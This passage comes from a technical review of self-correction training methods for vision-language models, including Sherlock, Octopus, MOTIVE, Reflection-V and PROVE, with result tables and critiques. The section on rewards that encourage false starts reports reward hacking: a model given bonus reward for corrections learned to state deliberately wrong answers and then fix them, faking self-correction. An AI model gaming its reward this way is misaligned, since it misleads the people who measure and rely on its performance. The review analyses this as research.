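| Fine-tuning | 80.0 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then preferences | 79.9 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then SC-Captioner | 80.5 | 80.2 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |

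Only SC-Captioner's revisions raised F1 here. F1 rose by 5.2 points from the untrained model's first caption to the trained model's second, and revision accounted for 0.9 of those points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, revision accounted for 0.7 of the 10.9 points gained.

The revisions mostly added to the captions. In all six comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report, across two models, two test sets and two sources of training captions, object recall rose and precision fell slightly. The trained model is therefore better at completing a caption than at removing hallucinations from it, which is disappointing because the method was meant to do both. The penalty for mistakes limits the loss of precision, which was 80.2 percent after revision with the penalty and 77.5 percent without it.

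Reinforcement learning on single captions, without a second draft, produced much of the benefit. Qwen2-VL-7B trained this way reached F1 scores of 70.6 for objects and 57.6 for attributes, compared with 71.6 and 57.7 for SC-Captioner's revised captions. The revised captions had a clearer lead on questions about how objects relate to one another, with 30.5 percent correct compared with 28.4 percent.

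### Rewriting a chain of reasoning

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) first tested whether existing reasoning models could recover from an error. They took solutions by LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, used a text-only model to introduce an error into one early step, and let the original models continue. Accuracy fell to about 25 percent. On MathVista, words such as "wait" or "check" appeared in only about a tenth of the continuations. In those cases, VL-Rethinker reached the right answer 63.8 percent of the time and LLaVA-CoT 27.9 percent.

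They then trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in three stages:

1. A preliminary model learned from 10,000 worked solutions and answered another 10,000 questions. The final model learned to write the dataset's better solutions, both from scratch and after seeing the preliminary model's attempts.
2. The researchers cut good solutions off at a random step and had the model finish them with noise added to the image. It learned to prefer the original endings, so that it would revise the faulty part of a solution and leave the rest alone.
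3. The model answered 5,000 questions without labels and revised each answer three times. If the three revised answers agreed, the last became a good example. The bad example was the first solution with its ending rewritten under noise. Ding and Zhang ran this stage twice.

The table gives average scores over eight tests. All the models started from the same Llama model, and each revised its answers three times.

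| Model | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, untrained | 58.7 | – |
| LLaVA-CoT | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Mulberry | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.4 | 48.2 |
| Sherlock, first stage | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Sherlock, second stage | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Sherlock, third stage | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Sherlock's revisions improved its average after every stage, while the other models gained nothing. LlamaV-o1's scores probably collapsed more because of format than judgement, since the request to correct didn't fit the sequence of prompts it had learned. As with captions, better first answers account for most of the progress, 5.4 of the 6.7 points. A majority vote over eight of Sherlock's answers scored 65.1, almost the same as revision, but took twice as long.

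In one example from the paper, the question was whether the centre of the left half of an optical illusion was smaller than the centre of the right half. Sherlock's first response described the two as identical in size but still answered "yes", and its revision changed the answer to "no". The first response had already described the sizes correctly, so the revision fixed an error in reasoning rather than a mistake about the image.

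### Rewards that encourage false starts

Reinforcement learning can only reward corrections that a model makes, and models seldom correct themselves. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" to answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and let the model continue. It corrected a wrong answer in 0.3 percent of cases and made a right one wrong in 0.2 percent, so accuracy went from 79.8 to 79.9 percent.

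An obvious remedy is to pay extra for corrections. The researchers tried these rewards, taken from earlier work:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

A model that can already solve the problem earns a reward of 0.75 for giving the right answer twice, but 1 for giving a wrong answer and then the right one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong answer and then replace it with the right one. Its general reasoning eventually got worse too. Its self-correction would have looked excellent if measured only by the difference between first and second answers. With a plain reward for a right final answer, the model didn't fake mistakes, but its two answers remained almost equally accurate throughout training.

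Octopus builds examples of self-correction by recombining parts of a model's responses. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct writes eight responses to a question, each containing a first solution, a marker and a second solution. A program can join any first solution to any second one, which gives 64 combinations. If four responses are wrong in both parts and four are right in both, none of the original responses corrects an error, but 16 of the combinations go from wrong to right. Training then uses a balanced selection of good and bad combinations.

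Octopus never rewards a wrong first answer for the correction that follows it. Early in training, it learns only from the second solution and keeps the first close to the model's earlier behaviour. Later it also learns from the first solution, but only when both solutions are right or both are wrong.

Training Octopus takes a lot of supervision. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 10,000 examples in which a larger Qwen3-VL model wrote the second solution after being given the correct answer. The reinforcement learning then used about 39,000 questions with known answers.

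Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 62.2 percent for the original model to 71.7 for Octopus. Ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per question reached 70.7, so Octopus's training added about one point, and each step took 28 percent less time. Combining solutions at random gave 68.6, which is good evidence that selecting successful corrections matters. On MMStar, Octopus's second solutions were more accurate than its first, and extra rounds of correction raised accuracy further.

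The model may learn something closer to solving the problem again than to finding its mistake. Each second solution is complete in itself. In a new combination, the model wrote the second solution without seeing the first, so it can't refer to the first solution's particular error. This could be an advantage, since Fan and colleagues' models corrected more mistakes when the faulty reasoning was removed from the input.

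### Learning when to leave an answer alone

A model that can revise its answers still needs a way to determine when to revise. On MathVista, Sherlock's accuracy rose from 52.0 to 54.0 percent when it always revised three times. When a separate verifier critiqued its answers and stopped the revisions at the first answer it accepted, accuracy reached 55.9 percent and computing time fell by about a third.

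Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, tried to train the model to make this decision. Their method, MOTIVE, gives the model five different yes-or-no prompts about its answer and averages the probabilities of "yes". If the average is at least 0.5, the answer stands. Otherwise the model tries again, giving at most three answers in total. During training, the model earns a reward for a right final answer and loses a little for each retry. The researchers also use the answer key to teach it to judge its answers accurately.

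They use five prompts because the wording affects accuracy so much. With the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changing only the verification prompt moved accuracy on one set of questions from 47.2 to 52.4 percent. Having the model write its own checking questions was no better, and three such questions worked worse than one. *VISCO*'s LookBack also relies on questions the model writes, but with much stronger models.

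Averaging helps most when the verdicts make different mistakes. If each verdict is right on average, with error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the mean of K verdicts has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging five uncorrelated verdicts reduces the variance to a fifth of a single verdict's, but 84 percent of it remains if the correlation between verdicts is 0.8. The five verdicts here are probably highly correlated because they come from one model with one set of image tokens.

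The table gives average accuracy over five tests, in percent. The last two columns give the share of decisions in which the model accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

| Model | One answer, untrained | Ordinary self-verification | MOTIVE | Right decisions, ordinary | Right decisions, MOTIVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
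| InternVL3-2B | 56.5 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 78.5 |

These gains look large, but they combine better answers with better decisions, and the ablations don't separate the two. The scores for reinforcement learning without verdict training match the untrained models' scores to two decimal places on all five tests, for all three models. Either the reinforcement learning changed nothing, which is hard to believe, or the row shows the untrained models' scores. The comparison between one prompt and five has a similar problem, because the one-prompt scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B are identical to those from the earlier experiment without training wherever both exist.

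The number of retries is also puzzling. On ScienceQA, the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 2.09 answers per question. Since it could retry each question at most twice, it must have rejected at least 54 percent of its first answers. Yet the untrained model gets 84.6 percent of these questions right on the first attempt, and Zhu and colleagues report that 90.1 percent of the trained model's decisions were right. These figures are consistent only if training made the first answers much worse or the researchers counted turns differently.

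### Rewarding attention to the image

Better decisions about text won't help much if the model has stopped using the image. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, found that after about 300 tokens of reasoning on MMMU, models' attention to the image had fallen to between 20 and 30 percent of its initial level. Attention is an uncertain guide to what a model uses, so they also deleted the image tokens partway through an answer and compared the probabilities of the next token with and without them:

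$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The score is 0 if deleting the image changes nothing and 1 if the probabilities with and without the image don't overlap. This score also fell sharply as the answers grew longer. OpenVLThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained with reinforcement learning, depended on the image even less than the original model.

The researchers trained their own model, Reflection-V, in two stages. For the first, they had a text-only reasoning model solve problems by repeatedly asking a vision-language model for details of the image. They kept only solutions that had needed more than one exchange, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 16,000 examples, with an extra reward whenever the answer was right:

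$$r_v = \frac{\text{attention to the image in the second half of the response}}{\text{attention to the image in the first half}}$$

The model can raise this ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 by doubling its attention in the second half, as intended, or by halving its attention in the first half. The formula gives the same result either way, but the accuracy reward should discourage the second option because the model needs to read the image at some point.

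Reflection-V-7B scored an average of 56.5 percent on five reasoning tests, compared with 49.0 for the original model. Its score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, rose from 49.5 to 53.9. In the ablations, removing the attention reward lowered the average on the five reasoning tests by about 1.2 points, and removing the first stage lowered it by about 3.8. Worked examples of going back to the image therefore seem to matter more than rewarding attention directly. These scores are for single answers, so they don't show how often a reflection turned a wrong answer into a right one.

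Jian and colleagues report that the trained model keeps attending to the image for longer. Training rewarded that attention, so the result is weak evidence of better checking. In VisualSwap, when the model itself wrote "let me check", its attention to the image also rose in one layer, but it still usually kept the old answer. Increasing attention by hand did help in VisualSwap, so the reward may do some good.

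Deleting the image tokens shows whether the model's next words depend on the image, but not whether the model would notice that something it wrote earlier contradicts the image, as a self-check must. Swapping the image would be a better test, but Reflection-V was not among VisualSwap's 15 models.

### One model that corrupts, verifies and repairs

Human-corrected captions and answer keys are expensive. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, start from ordinary captions that are already correct and have the model produce the errors. In their method, PROVE, a single model does three jobs under different prompts:

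1. It proposes a small change to the caption that makes an object, attribute, count or relation wrong, and a program carries out the change.
2. It checks the altered caption against the image, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. It repairs the caption using the verdict and explanation, then checks the result in the same way as before.

In one example, the image shows four divers in front of an altar, and the model changes "four divers" in the caption to "five divers". The first check finds only four divers, the repair restores the original number, and the second check accepts the caption.

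The corruption earns 1 point if the first check accepts it and 0.5 if the second check rejects the repair. The repair earns 0.8 if the second check accepts it and 0.7 if the two verdicts differ. Both lose a little for changing too much text. In the divers example, the first check rejected the corruption and the second accepted the repair, so the repair earns almost 1.5 points and the corruption earns slightly less than zero.

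Now suppose the model miscounts the divers, so both checks accept "five" and the repair changes nothing. The corruption earns almost 1 point and the repair earns 0.8, although the caption is still false. The correct caption was available from the start, but neither reward depends on whether the repair matches it. Only corruptions and repairs receive points, so training doesn't directly favour lenient verdicts. But all three jobs share the same weights, and Huang and colleagues warn that the verifier can reinforce its own mistakes of perception.

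They therefore checked the process against labels from outside the loop. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-2B before and after training on 48,000 captioned images.

| Outside audit | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right verdicts on a fixed set of captions | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| Right verdicts within the loop | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Repairs that fix the error and change little else | 55.2% | 73.4% |
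| Corruption, both verdicts and repair all correct | 40.8% | 64.2% |

This is stronger evidence of learned correction than a rise in final accuracy. The repair step starts from a caption that already contains an error, so a better first draft can't explain the result. But these are planted errors of the four kinds used in training, and Saito and colleagues found planted errors much easier to detect than a model's natural ones. The audit doesn't show how well PROVE would repair captions the model had written itself.

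PROVE raised the average score from 83.2 to 86.9 percent on four outside benchmarks that test whether a model can distinguish closely matched descriptions. Training on a larger model's verdicts gave 86.3 percent, and training on the model's own verdicts without any repair gave 85.7. PROVE's lead over training on the larger model's verdicts is small, and it used 88 GPU-hours compared with 73.

The improvement transfers only partly. When the researchers left one kind of error out of training, the model kept about half of its gain on that kind. Over three training runs, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points on ViVerBench, a benchmark from research on visual verifiers, and by 0.9 on MathVista.

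### When agreement is the reward

PROVE's internal pass rate, the share of repairs that its own verifier accepts, measures agreement within one model. It rose from 36.0 to 63.3 percent during training, and the outside scores rose over the same period. Between steps 450 and 600, however, the pass rate made one of its largest gains, from 46.3 to 56.6 percent, while the average on three broader benchmarks fell very slightly, from 60.4 to 60.2.

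Some methods use agreement between answers as their only training signal. In *EvoLMM* (2025), one copy of a model writes questions about unlabelled images and another answers each question several times. The reward grows with the share of answers that agree, so even two matching answers out of five receive some reward. This makes sense if right answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do.

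Language priors break that assumption, as with the five-legged dogs in Vo and colleagues' study. If a model answers "four" in all five attempts, a reward for agreement gives that answer the highest score, and training makes it more likely. Answers from the prior are the easiest to repeat because they hardly depend on the image. A model could therefore become more consistent while its grounding gets worse. Sherlock's third stage carries some of this risk because it selects good examples by whether three revisions agree.

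*Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives an example that fits this account. A model trained with an earlier method to give consistent answers did well on a chart but called a metal ledge a "ramp surface" in a real scene. The paper suggests the language model probably fell back on a plausible answer. One wrong answer can't show that the model had come to rely less on the image, and it might have misread the ledge.

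Jian and colleagues' deletion test comes closer to measuring such a drift. They compared OpenVLThinker with the model it was trained from and found that it relied less on the image. But OpenVLThinker was rewarded for correct answers, not for agreement. If training can weaken grounding even when answers are checked against a key, a reward with no outside check seems unlikely to protect it.

The method in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens* instead rewards answers that remain consistent under geometric and semantic changes. This is harder than repeating an answer, though a model could pass a simple version of the test by relying on prior knowledge, for example by answering that a dog has four legs however the image is rotated. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026), which also trains on internal consistency, reports gains of 1.9 to 3.6 points on its percentage-based tests of image understanding,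 but acknowledges that the model's question-answering component limits the quality of the training signal. The survey by Chen and colleagues similarly finds that, across the field, self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy called ViDeR, which hides the parts of the image that the model attended to while reasoning and measures how much less likely that reasoning becomes. It then uses the drop to adjust the reward for giving the most frequent answer. If a model wrote "four legs" based on what is typical rather than on the image, hiding the legs should make little difference, and the answer should receive a smaller reward. The measure needs no labels, but it can't catch a misreading because it detects only whether the reasoning depends on the image, not whether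 it is accurate.
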